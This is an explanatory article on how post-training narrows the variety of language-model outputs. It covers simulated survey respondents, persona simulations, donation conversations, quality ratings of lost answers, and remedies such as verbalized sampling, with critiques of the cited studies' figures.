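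*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) presents a test to tell these cases apart. It uses an earlier experiment in which people twice picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". For each word, the researchers measured the distance between one person's two colours and the distance between different people's colours. Their score is the difference between the two distances, divided by √2 and averaged over people. If two people's choices are typically 40 units apart and one person's own choices are 20 apart, the score is about 14. The score is close to zero if everyone agrees, and also if everyone answers at random from the same distribution.

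Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 participants with each of several open 7-billion-parameter models, and every model scored well below the human score of 15.82. They tried to create distinct individuals by raising the temperature and by adding personas that gave a race, gender, home town, age and occupation. For comparison, they put an unrelated Wikipedia sentence before the question, either intact or with its words scrambled. These sentences increased diversity more than the personas or the temperature did, which suggests that the personas weren't creating distinct individuals.

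In a second test, people and models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the probability that a population held more than one concept of each word. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians, about whom people disagree more. Most models scored lower, and they generally showed no more diversity about politicians than about animals. The simulated participants often disagreed with each other at least as much as real people do, but their disagreements didn't form the consistent patterns that would suggest different points of view.

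Murthy and colleagues paired each aligned model with one that had not been through preference training. The aligned models were generally less diverse, but preference training lowered the colour score by only about 0.5, so most of the gap with people probably existed before that training. The researchers dropped the results of the only base model because it gave too many invalid answers, so the study doesn't compare base and aligned models. In two of the pairs, the models were trained separately from the same base model, so they may also have been trained on different example answers.

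The study offers little support for typicality bias in human raters, because language models rather than people made the preference judgements in every pair where both models gave usable answers.

### Surveys with newer models

Silicon sampling is the standard method for simulated surveys. A researcher gives the model a short description of a person, called a persona, and asks a survey question, then repeats this with many personas and adds up the answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues as finding that simulated populations have a smaller effective sample size than the people they represent. A thousand simulated respondents who largely repeat one another provide less information than a thousand people.

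Jang and colleagues tested how much gpt-4o's answers vary when it plays the same persona repeatedly. Each persona specified race, sex, age, education, income and party. The questions had five-point answer scales and came from OpinionQA, a collection based on Pew Research Center surveys. When the model answered the same question 50 times as the same persona, at a temperature of 1, all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases, and at least 45 were identical in 80%.

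A persona with six attributes describes thousands of people who wouldn't all agree, so its answers should vary, even though one real person might give the same answer 50 times. The collapse would do less harm if different personas settled on different answers in the right proportions, as in the example of two groups that disagree, but they didn't. With 100 personas for each of 100 questions, the average total variation distance from the real results was 0.46, so on average 46% of simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match the real distribution. (In the 60/40 example, the distance is 0.28 at γ = 5.) Copying the personas from the people who had answered each question didn't help, so a poor choice of personas wasn't the cause.

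The personas also got differences between the parties wrong. On a set of these questions, the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was in the same direction as the real one only 64% of the time. Varying the option order and question wording across personas raised this to 76% and cut the distance from the real results to 0.36. Sharpening can explain why a persona never varies, but it doesn't explain partisan gaps in the wrong direction well.

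### Describing a population and acting as one of its members

The same model, gpt-4o, did much better when Jang and colleagues asked it for the percentage of the public that would choose each option instead of having it answer as personas. The distance from the real results fell to 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where these estimates were worst, they were closer to the real results than the personas' answers were (0.34 compared with 0.49). The model seems to encode roughly how opinion is divided, even though its simulated respondents don't reflect it.

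Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared such estimates with people's guesses about how members of a given group would answer. GPT-4's stated percentages were off by 0.204 on average, and the human guesses by 0.250. Meister and colleagues warn against treating this as success, because people are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think. The models' training data may also have included the published survey results. Jang and colleagues point out that nobody can check the estimates in advance for a new population with no survey data.

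Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emulate or Estimate?* that research on simulated opinion looks contradictory partly because it mixes these two tasks. They compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey. To avoid bias from the order of the options, they had the models answer in their own words, as if in an interview, and used another model to sort the replies into Pew's categories. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real answers.

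| | Playing respondents, base | Playing respondents, post-trained | Stating percentages, base | Stating percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Post-training made all three models worse at playing respondents, even though the researchers raised the temperature to 1.5 for the post-trained versions. Post-training made two of the models slightly better at stating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on stating percentages, did best with 0.14.

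The base models were more accurate than the post-trained models, but still not good. Assuming that every option is equally popular gives a distance of 0.27, about the same as the base models' simulated respondents. The base models clearly beat that assumption on a second measure, which accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale. Their mistakes tended to be neighbouring answers, such as "somewhat" instead of "very". All three post-trained models were further from the truth than an even split on the first measure, and two of them were on the second.

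Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured the differences between six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, people with high incomes, and Protestants. In the base models, the groups differed about 70% as much as they do in reality, and in the post-trained models about twice as much. The researchers describe this as consistent with stereotyped personas.

Sharpening could turn a base model that understates the differences between groups into one that exaggerates them, even if the model learns no new stereotypes. Suppose two groups really split 60/40 and 40/60, a difference of 20 points. A base model that shows 70% of that difference would split them 57/43 and 43/57. Sharpening with an exponent of 3 would then produce 70/30 and 30/70, which is twice the real difference.

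This may also explain why studies disagree about the differences between simulated groups. Jang and colleagues cite a study by Boelaert and colleagues as finding that these differences collapse, whereas Grief-Albert and colleagues found that they double. Four of the six groups in the Grief-Albert study are political opponents answering questions about the economy, on which they often favour different options. Sharpening drives such groups apart, but it would make groups that favour the same option more alike. Nobody has yet tested this by sorting survey questions according to whether the groups agree.

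Sharpening doesn't account for everything, though. If it only enlarged the differences between groups, the pairs that differ most in reality should still mostly differ most in the simulation. This held for the larger Olmo model, where the rank correlation with the real differences was 0.61 before post-training and 0.59 after. In the other two models, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.54 and from 0.68 to 0.35. With only six groups, these correlations are imprecise. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-training also gives the model a fixed character, the helpful assistant, who then imitates a Republican or a Protestant. They acknowledge that a loss of randomness alone could produce the same results.

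### Where the variation is lost

If the typicality theory were the main explanation for these failures, they would appear mostly after preference training. Jang and colleagues looked at this with a simpler task, asking models 200 times to choose among a few options with given probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. GPT-4o chose A all 200 times. When the researchers swapped the percentages, it chose B instead, so it was using the stated probabilities to pick the more likely option.

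They then ran five tasks of this type on each stage of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3. The distance from the requested probabilities was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. SFT and DPO each increased the distance by about the same amount. A version of Mistral 7B whose developers describe only SFT was also much worse than its base model, at 0.45 compared with 0.20. More training doesn't by itself cause the problem, since a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on code, but not on instructions, did slightly better than its base model.

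This test measured whether models follow stated probabilities, not whether they reproduce public opinion, and its base models had at most about 8 billion parameters. But the result is consistent with the comparisons of training stages on poems and stories.

### A conversation about a donation

Many simulations involve a conversation rather than single survey answers. Zhang and colleagues tested simulated conversations using PersuasionForGood, a collection of online conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate part of a small task payment to Save the Children. The dataset includes the amount donated in each conversation, which can be zero, so researchers can compare simulated behaviour with what a person did.

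For 200 of these conversations, a model played the person asked to donate, with a persona matching the original participant, and GPT-4.1 played the persuader. Under direct prompting, the model wrote one reply at each turn. Under verbalized sampling, it wrote several possible replies with probabilities, and a program chose one. In one version, the model decided how many replies to write, and the program picked one at random with equal chances. In the other, the model always wrote five, and the program picked according to the stated probabilities. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on what real participants had said in 739 other conversations.

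Two metrics measure how closely the simulated donations match the real ones, and lower is better for both. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares the two sets of donations as a whole. It is the largest gap, across all amounts, between the share of people who gave that amount or less and the same share in the simulation, so 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The L1 distance is the average absolute difference, apparently in dollars, between each simulated donation and that of the person whose persona the model was given.

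| Method | KS statistic | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.390 | 0.649 |
| Several replies, no probabilities | 0.287 | 0.638 |
| Verbalized sampling, equal chances | 0.198 | 0.625 |
| Verbalized sampling, stated probabilities | 0.246 | 0.628 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on real conversations | 0.119 | 0.608 |

Verbalized sampling roughly halved the KS statistic but barely changed the L1 distance. The first four rows show the averages from the paper's appendix, which match the individual results only if two of the nine models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 235B, are left out. With all nine models, the first version of verbalized sampling still lowers the KS statistic from 0.423 to 0.213, but the L1 distance only from 0.685 to 0.636.

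The two scores can diverge like this because a model can produce the right mix of donations without predicting who gives what. Suppose half of all people donate nothing and the other half donate $1. A model that always donates 50 cents is off by 50 cents every time, and its KS statistic is 0.5. A model that flips a coin between nothing and $1 has a KS statistic of 0, because its donations have the right distribution. But it is right only half the time and off by $1 otherwise, so its average error is still 50 cents. Verbalized sampling seems to have similarly made the simulated population more realistic without making the model much better at predicting individuals.

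Even the model trained on real conversations had an L1 distance of 0.608, so a short persona may be a poor predictor of how much someone will give. The improved simulation is more reliable for estimating how donations are distributed, but almost no better for predicting which donors will respond to an appeal.

Asking for several replies without probabilities produced about half of the improvement in the KS statistic. Picking replies with equal chances worked better than following the model's stated probabilities, although the two versions also differed in how many replies the model wrote.

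By the KS statistic, GPT-4.1 with verbalized sampling fits the real donations less closely than the trained Llama model does, although Zhang and colleagues write that the two match. The better version of GPT-4.1 scored 0.211, against 0.119 for Llama. Only DeepSeek-R1 matched Llama, with 0.114. With 200 conversations in each sample, a statistic of up to about 0.14 could be due to chance, so the donations from Llama and DeepSeek-R1 could have come from the same distribution as the real ones.

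The KS statistic doesn't show which error verbalized sampling corrected, because a simulated population that is too generous can get the same score as one that is too uniform. The persuader was also a model, GPT-4.1, and its style of persuasion may explain some of the remaining difference from real donations.

The simulated participants' language also became more varied. The next table shows averages across models, with the equal-chances version of verbalized sampling. The last column is a standard readability score, given as an American school grade.

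| | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Distinct-3 | Semantic diversity | Reading level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 5.1 |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 5.2 |
| Trained Llama | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| People | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 3.6 |

Verbalized sampling closed more than half of the gap between models and people in semantic diversity, but only about two-fifths of the gap in distinct-1. Part of the distinct-1 gap may come from the length of the replies. The models also still wrote at a higher reading level than people do in these chats. The semantic score compares replies within one conversation, so it shows that each simulated person repeated themselves less, but it doesn't measure whether the simulated people differed more from one another.

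Two conversations printed in the paper illustrate the change. With direct prompting, the participant cheerfully gives $1, and the two sides then exchange thanks and good wishes until the conversation ends. With verbalized sampling, a participant short of money considers giving 10 cents, then decides to keep the full $2 for groceries. A real person could do either, but a simulated population made up only of people like the first participant would badly mislead a charity.

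### The case for simulation

In their 2025 position paper, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis and colleagues accept that models show too little diversity, among other faults, but think these problems can be solved. They argue that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, and that more detailed descriptions of participants and training on social science data could make them more widely useful.

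The argument for using simulated people in pilot studies is that pilots don't need exact proportions. Even a simulated population that is too uniform can help a researcher choose between two wordings of a question or find instructions that participants might misunderstand. If the researcher then tests promising results on real participants, a mistake in the simulation does little harm. But the experiments by Park and colleagues show that this use has limits, because a simulation that gives one answer in every condition can't help a researcher choose which treatment to test.

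Richer descriptions of each person would make sharpening less harmful. In the 60/40 example, the model is told only that each person belongs to the public, so sharpening turns a real disagreement into near-unanimity. Now suppose the model has long interviews with 100 people and can predict from them, with 95% confidence, whether each one supports the tax. It gives 60 people a 95% chance of support and the other 40 a 5% chance, for an expected total of 59 supporters. Sharpening pushes these chances to nearly 100% and nearly 0%, but the total only rises to about 60, because the interviews leave little uncertainty about each person's view. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) supports this approach in its title.

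The PersuasionForGood experiment supports training on human data. The small Llama model trained on real conversations matched the real mix of donations more closely, by the KS statistic, than eight of the nine larger models did with any form of prompting. It had less of an advantage at matching individual donors, since four of the nine got a lower L1 distance with their best form of prompting. Its vocabulary and reading level were also close to those of real participants.

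Both remedies need data from people, which reduces the savings that make simulation attractive. A long interview costs more than a survey question, and a model trained on one charity's donors may not predict another's. Researchers also need human answers to check whether a simulation works for their question, and success on one question doesn't guarantee success on the next. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* describes one study of laptop buyers in which GPT-3.5's estimates of what people would pay for storage and memory ranged from 64% to 90% of the real figures. In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published an article titled "Can AI stand in for human survey-takers? Not really". Pew's surveys supply the human answers in much of this research.

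## Are the lost answers as good as the ones that remain?

Some of the lost answers are just as good. When a model keeps naming the same few US states, the states it leaves out are equally correct. For jokes and stories, nobody has shown that the lost answers were as good, and many clearly weren't, because base models write a lot of bad prose. The typicality theory depends on the lost answers being about as good as the ones that remain, since a small bias can only decide between answers of nearly equal quality.

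### What 25 raters thought of each answer

Jiang and colleagues chose 50 open-ended requests and 15 answers to each, and had 25 people rate each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. For each of 500 pairs of answers to the same request, 25 people also chose one of five options, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, with the two being similar as the middle option.

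The raters often disagreed, and on some pairs the options got almost equal support. But two jokes can tie on average even if no rater finds them equally good.

Even a tie on average is hard to establish with 25 people. If 13 prefer one joke and 12 prefer the other, anywhere from about 32% to 72% of the wider population could prefer the first.

An open-ended request can also have better and worse answers. One request was for a two-sentence Google ad for a car-cleaning service, with at most 30 characters per sentence. Raters saw two answers that both broke the limit, but the first line was 73 characters long in one and 39 in the other.

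All these ratings are of answers that models still give. They show that people can disagree about which of two such answers is better, but not how people would rate the answers that models have stopped giving.

### How well automatic scores match people's ratings

Jiang and colleagues compared the average human ratings with automatic scores from reward models, from language models acting as judges, and from perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. They then dropped the answers with unusually high or low human ratings, which left 598 of the 750, and repeated the comparison. The table shows some of the rank correlations.

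| Automatic score | All 750 answers | 598 answers of similar quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o as judge, overall quality | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Skywork reward model, version 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Perplexity under Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.08 | 0.01 |

They conclude that automatic scores match people less well when answers are of similar quality. But removing extreme cases nearly always lowers a correlation, even if the judge is as accurate as before. If the average ratings follow a bell curve, dropping the most extreme fifth would by itself lower a correlation of 0.43 to about 0.30, and 0.46 to about 0.32. That would account for most of the fall for GPT-4o and all of it for the Tulu reward model.

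A reward model whose scores correlate with people's ratings at only 0.35 will give different scores to many answers that people like equally, and preference training then magnifies those differences.

The perplexity scores did nearly as well as GPT-4o on the full set. Presumably a higher score means more predictable text, in which case people tended to prefer predictable answers here too. As with HelpSteer, this could be because clear, complete answers are easier to predict.

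### The objection that alignment removes bad text

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, propose that alignment removes only unhelpful information from a model's answers. They also note that aligned models write longer answers. If a base model gives one argument for a policy in one answer and a different argument in the next, an aligned model might put both in every answer. The answers would then be more alike, but a reader would learn more from each one.

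This works for arguments and advice, where one answer can include several points, but less well for a story, which usually has one plot.

Stories nevertheless provide some of the best evidence for the objection. Karouzos and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini preferred the finished Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the Vendi score had fallen from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the finished models. The base model's stories therefore won less than 3% of comparisons. A story as good as the finished models' should win about half of its comparisons, so at most about 6% of the base model's stories, or roughly one in 16, can have been that good. By this judge's standards, most of the variety in the base model's stories was among worse stories.

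However, a base model can write a good idea badly. A story with an original plot may lose because it wanders off the prompt or ends mid-scene. The comparison shows that the finished models write better stories on average, but it doesn't show that the plots they stopped using were worse. A skilled writer might have written a better story from one of those plots than from another plot about a lighthouse keeper.

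Variety can also be worth having even if the average answer is worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model got 56% of its attempts right and the finished Think model got 93%. But with 16 attempts at each problem, every Olmo model solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once. A writer willing to read 16 drafts may care more about the best draft than about the average. If 6% of the base model's stories were good, a set of 16 would contain at least one good story about 63% of the time.

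### Separating errors from narrowing

When a program can check answers, researchers can separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of variety among right ones. Karouzos and colleagues did this for six benchmarks by measuring the average distance between the embeddings of all 16 answers to a prompt, then measuring it again for only the correct answers. Suppose post-training lowers the first distance by 0.20 and the second by 0.10. Half of the lost diversity would then be narrowing among correct answers, and the other half would come from removing errors, which tend to differ from each other and from the correct answers.

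| Task | What counts as correct | Share of the loss that is narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval: following instructions | The answer obeys the format rules | 83% |
| Three sets of mathematics problems | The final answer is right | 57–64% |
| MBPP: short Python programs | The program passes its tests | 38% |
| HumanEval: Python functions | The function passes its tests | under 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that both sides of the argument are partly right, and that how far each is right depends on the task. Post-training mostly removed errors on HumanEval, while on IFEval it mostly made acceptable answers more alike.

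The amount of variety lost can be small even when the share is large. On GSM8K, the Vendi score of the correct answers fell from about 1.7 in the base model to between 1.3 and 1.6 in the finished models. There wasn't much variety to lose, because all the correct answers to a problem reach the same number.

The result for HumanEval may also depend on the measure. Karouzos and colleagues report that correct programs became more alike in structure as well as in their embeddings. The finished Think model's correct programs had an average structural distance of 0.53 on HumanEval. The base model's figure was 0.89, but that was on MBPP, so the two aren't directly comparable.

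Of the six benchmarks, IFEval is the most like creative writing, because many different texts can satisfy its rules. The 83% is therefore some evidence that models also lose good stories, but "correct" on IFEval only means that an answer follows the format rules. A dull or confused answer of the right length passes, so some of the narrowing measured on IFEval may be the removal of bad writing that the program couldn't detect.

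The same difficulty is worse for stories, because no program can tell whether a story is good enough to keep. Most of the lost stories may count as narrowing if researchers accept any coherent story, but as errors if they accept only stories good enough to publish. Researchers would also have to decide whether an unexpected turn makes a story better or worse, whereas a strange method in a mathematics problem is still correct if it reaches the right number.

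### Variety among answers that are good enough

Another approach is to count how many different good answers a model can give, rather than measure how much it has lost. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, using 108 programming tasks that specified the input but not what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results.

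Post-trained models did better than base models on this measure, and models trained with reinforcement learning did better than SFT models. But among valid programs alone, preference-trained models produced more duplicates than SFT models. A model can produce more duplicates and still do better on the measure if more of its programs are valid. For example, a model that writes 8 valid programs out of 32, all doing different things, has 8 usable ideas. One that writes 28 valid programs doing 14 different things has 14, even though half of its valid programs are duplicates.

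One of the paper's two formulas may overstate diversity because it compares programs in pairs and, as printed, counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. A model that writes the same valid program half the time and an invalid one the other half would score about 0.5, while a model that always writes the valid program would score zero. The paper's other formula counts only distinct valid programs, so it doesn't have this problem.

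Shypula and colleagues also tested stories, using 100 prompts from the same Reddit collection that Karouzos and colleagues used. Since a story can't pass or fail a test, GPT-4.1 mini gave each story a quality score *q* between 0 and 1, and gave each pair a similarity score *s*. The score for a pair was

$$q_1\,q_2\,(1-s)$$

Preference-trained models scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than base models, and higher than SFT models by a similar margin. Without the quality scores, they scored lower than both, because their stories were much more alike than those of base models (by 4.6 standard deviations) or SFT models (by 2.4).

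The formula gives quality more weight than difference. Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.3 and a difference, 1 − *s*, of 0.8. Their score is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.07. If training raises the quality to 0.8 and halves the difference to 0.4, the score rises to about 0.26. Doubling the quality of every story quadruples the score, so the stories could lose up to three-quarters of their difference before the score fell below its original value.

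This may be a reasonable way to weigh the two for someone who needs usable story ideas, and it suggests that such a person should usually choose a preference-trained model over its base model. But it doesn't show that the lost stories were bad. Shypula and colleagues held quality roughly constant only when they compared valid programs, and in that comparison preference training reduced variety. They made no such comparison for stories.

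### Similar meaning in a different form

Whether a lost answer matters also depends on how different it was from those that remain. Most of the evidence measures this with embeddings, which match human judgement only moderately. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three people rate the overall similarity of 90 pairs of answers from Jiang and colleagues' data. Three people then rated how similar each pair was in meaning and, separately, in form.

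One pair of answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, high enough to count as convergence in *Artificial Hivemind*. People rated the pair's similarity 3 out of 5 for meaning, 1 for form and 2 overall. Across all pairs, embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with people's ratings of meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised this to 0.61. The correlation between embedding similarity and ratings of form was 0.14, which could be due to chance. People's ratings of form depended more on visible features such as lists, headings and length.

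People's overall ratings depended on both meaning and form, but more on meaning. Qiu and colleagues edited some of the pairs to vary the form while keeping the content the same, so form may matter less in ordinary answers. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found that embedding similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers express the same idea.

Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests, using 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. For each measure, they calculated the average distance between answers to the same request from one model, $D_{\text{intra}}$, and from two different models, $D_{\text{inter}}$. They combined these with the distance between random answers to any of the requests, $D_{\text{random}}$:

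$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}$$

A score of 1 means two models' answers are as alike as two answers from one model, and 0 means they are no more alike than random answers.

| Measure | One model | Two models | Random answers | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
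| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Stock openings | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Qiu and colleagues summarise this as models saying similar things in different words. But part of the contrast comes from the formula. Random answers mostly respond to different requests, so their meanings are far apart regardless of the models, which raises *N* for embeddings. A stock opening such as "Certainly!" can begin an answer to any request, so the openings of random answers differ hardly more than those of two models' answers to the same request, which lowers *N* for openings. Qiu and colleagues accept that the random comparison suits some measures less well, and treat the scores as a relative ranking. The distances themselves show that answers from two models are still clearly further apart in meaning than answers from one model.

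Newer models seem more repetitive than older ones, but not more like each other in every way. Across 15 open models released between 2024 and 2026, 22 of the 25 measures changed clearly for outputs from the same model, and 17 of those showed more repetition. For outputs from different models, 14 of the 21 measures that changed showed more difference. However, the distance between models fell by 10% when measured with embeddings, while sentence-by-sentence matching showed it rising by about the same percentage. The models also differed in size and design, so the trend can't be attributed to alignment alone.

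Two models can also become more alike during preference training. The average embedding distance between Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 fell from 0.25 after SFT to 0.17 after DPO. This could be because preference data favour the same typical answers or the same good ones. We can't tell which from the 25 measures, because none of them rates quality.

Readers may not care that two models use different headings for the same advice. But wording is a large part of a poem's quality, so two poems with the same idea can be quite different answers. A measure that treats them as repeats overstates the loss of variety.

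### When the judge may prefer typical text

The two main results about story quality come from the same judge, GPT-4.1 mini. If its scores favor typical text, the stories that remain after alignment will score higher than the lost ones even when people would like both equally. Losing good but unusual stories would then look like an improvement in quality.

Researchers have found a preference for predictable text in some model judges and little or none in others. It isn't clear whether GPT-4.1 mini has this bias.

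A bias of the size found in human raters couldn't produce a win rate of 97%. If α is 0.57, as estimated from HelpSteer, two equally good stories would have to differ by about 6 in log-probability per token for one to win 97% of the time. That is roughly ten times the standard deviation in the HelpSteer pairs. So stories from the finished Olmo models are probably better on average, though when two stories are of similar quality, a small bias could still determine which one wins.

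The judge could also favour a familiar style, since the Instruct model was trained partly on answers from GPT models. But a preference for GPT-like writing can't be the whole explanation, because the Think model won just as often and its example answers came from other developers' models.

### What would establish a tie

A convincing test would use plots that appear in a base model's stories but that the aligned model has stopped producing. The same writers would turn both these plots and the aligned model's usual ones into finished stories of equal length, and readers would compare the stories without knowing where the plots came from. This would keep the base model's poor writing from affecting how readers judge its ideas. An aligned model could write the stories more cheaply, but it might turn every plot into one of its usual ones.

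The test would need many readers. In the example of jokes A and E, if raters prefer the better joke 55% of the time, its advantage is enough to overcome a threefold difference in typicality. To call two jokes tied, researchers would therefore have to show that the preference is within about five percentage points of an even split. That takes around 850 independent judgements for a single pair, many times more than the 25 in *Artificial Hivemind*. Pooling many pairs could show whether lost answers are as good on average, but it would hide cases where some were much better and others much worse. Asking the same readers twice would show whether an even split comes from indifference or from firm but opposite tastes.

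Even a very large sample would not by itself separate quality from any typicality bias, because raters' choices reflect both. If 53% of raters prefer the more typical of two jokes, that joke may be slightly better, or the two may be equally good and the raters slightly biased toward the typical one.

Researchers could tell these apart by changing how familiar an answer is. For example, they could show some readers an unusual metaphor several times before asking them to compare it with a typical one. If those readers then liked it as much as the typical one, its low rating was probably due to unfamiliarity. This would work less well for jokes, which stop being funny when heard too often.

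We can be most certain that answers are equally good when they are equal by definition, as with random numbers, and aligned models have clearly lost some of those answers. We don't yet know how many of the plots missing from their stories were as good as the ones that remain.

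## Can the lost variety be recovered?

Users can recover much of the lost variety by asking for several answers at once, and developers can recover some through further training. Raising the temperature helps much less. These differences also help test explanations of mode collapse, since a good explanation should predict which remedies work.

### Temperature and negative prompting

The obvious remedies are to make sampling more random or to tell the model what to avoid (negative prompting). Thennal D K and Hatzel tried both on their story prompts and found that neither made the stories much less alike. They measured this with a small, inexpensive judge that agreed with people on 77% of triplets, compared with 82% for their best automatic method. If the judge's mistakes are random, its results would show only about half of any real change, so an improvement of 20 percentage points would look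 like 11. The experiments could therefore have missed a small gain in variety, but probably not a large one.

Temperature acts on one token at a time, so raising it can't simply reverse a sharpening of the distribution over whole texts. It can also make a model incoherent before the ideas become more varied, as it did with text-davinci-002. Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, found a similar limit in translation and summarisation, where quality held fairly steady up to a temperature of 1.0 and fell sharply above it. These limits are weak evidence about the cause of the lost variety, because temperature would fail in the same way whatever made good ideas rare.

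### How verbalized sampling works

Zhang and colleagues derive a remedy from their theory, which they call verbalized sampling. The user replaces a prompt such as "Tell me a joke about coffee" with "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities. Tell me a joke about coffee." The model returns five jokes, each with a stated probability such as 0.18 or 0.07. The user can keep all five or have a program pick one according to those probabilities.

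The argument for asking for several answers at once starts from a completely collapsed model, which always gives the most likely completion. If the prompt asks for one joke, the model gives the same joke every time. If the prompt asks for five, the model gives a list. The list may also be the same every time, but a program that picks from it at random will tell five different jokes equally often. If the prompt also asks for each joke's probability, the program can use those probabilities to weight its picks, so it could reproduce an uneven distribution like the base model's.

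Zhang and colleagues prove that a collapsed model could in this way reproduce the base model's distribution exactly. They also show that if every stated probability is within ε of the right one, the program's chance of picking each text will be too. But they construct the ideal reply by writing the base model's probabilities into it, one for every possible text. This proves that such a reply exists, but not that a model would give it. A list of five jokes could hold only a small part of that reply.

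The paper's own illustration differs from the ideal reply. It presents the joke about the police report as the base model's most likely joke, so that joke should be first in the list, with the highest probability, but it is missing. The five stated probabilities add up to 0.62, so the remaining 0.38 could belong to other jokes, including the missing one.

### What it achieves, and what a plain list achieves

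Zhang and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with direct prompting and with a plain list, where the user asks for five jokes without mentioning probabilities. For poems, stories and jokes, they collected 30 answers to each prompt, requesting five at a time with the two list methods. They also asked people to rate pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The last row of the table comes from their 40 questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state. The last column gives the plain list's improvement over direct prompting as a share of verbalized sampling's improvement.

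| | Direct prompting | Plain list | Verbalized sampling | Share achieved by plain list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity, poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 66% |
| Semantic diversity, stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% | 59% |
| Semantic diversity, jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 89% |
| Human rating, poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 35% |
| Human rating, stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 | 6% |
| Human rating, jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 93% |
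| Valid answers covered | 10% | 64% | 67% | 95% |

For jokes and factual questions, most of the gain comes from asking for several answers, and the probabilities add little. When a model writes a list, it can see its earlier jokes and avoid repeating them, which it can't do when it gets the same request in 30 separate conversations.

The results differ for stories, where the plain list achieved more than half of the improvement as measured by embeddings but almost none according to human raters. If the raters are right, asking for probabilities helps with stories in a way that a plain list doesn't. But the human study was small, with 90 pairs per task shared among the three methods, so a difference of 0.30 on a four-point scale is only suggestive. The paper's headline figure, a 25.7% improvement in human ratings, matches the result for poems. The improvement was 12% for stories and 64% for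 jokes.

The automatic scores can also overstate the variety of any method that uses lists. Suppose a model returned the same five jokes in each of six lists. Of the 435 possible pairs among the 30 jokes, only 75 would contain two copies of the same joke. If different jokes are all about equally far apart, the semantic diversity score would be 83% of the score for 30 different jokes, even though a user who made six requests would notice the repetition at once.

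Asking the model to reason step by step before it gave a single answer barely helped with poems (12.2%) or stories (23.2%). Combining that instruction with verbalized sampling gave the highest diversity on all three tasks (25.8% for poems, 38.2% for stories and 62.9% for jokes). Raising the temperature as well as using verbalized sampling made poems more diverse, but it wasn't a substitute for verbalized sampling.

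Standard verbalized sampling, the simplest version of the method, made poems more varied but lowered their quality. Compared with direct prompting, quality fell by 4.3 points in two smaller models and by 2.7 in two larger ones, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which typically gave poems scores in the 60s. Asking for a plain list lowered quality by 2.2 and 1.1 points. Part of the extra variety from verbalized sampling may therefore be variety among slightly worse texts. When the models reasoned first, quality fell by only 0.1 points in the smaller models and rose by 1.6 in the larger ones. The larger models also gained more variety with reasoning, 9.6 points compared with 6.4 for the standard version.

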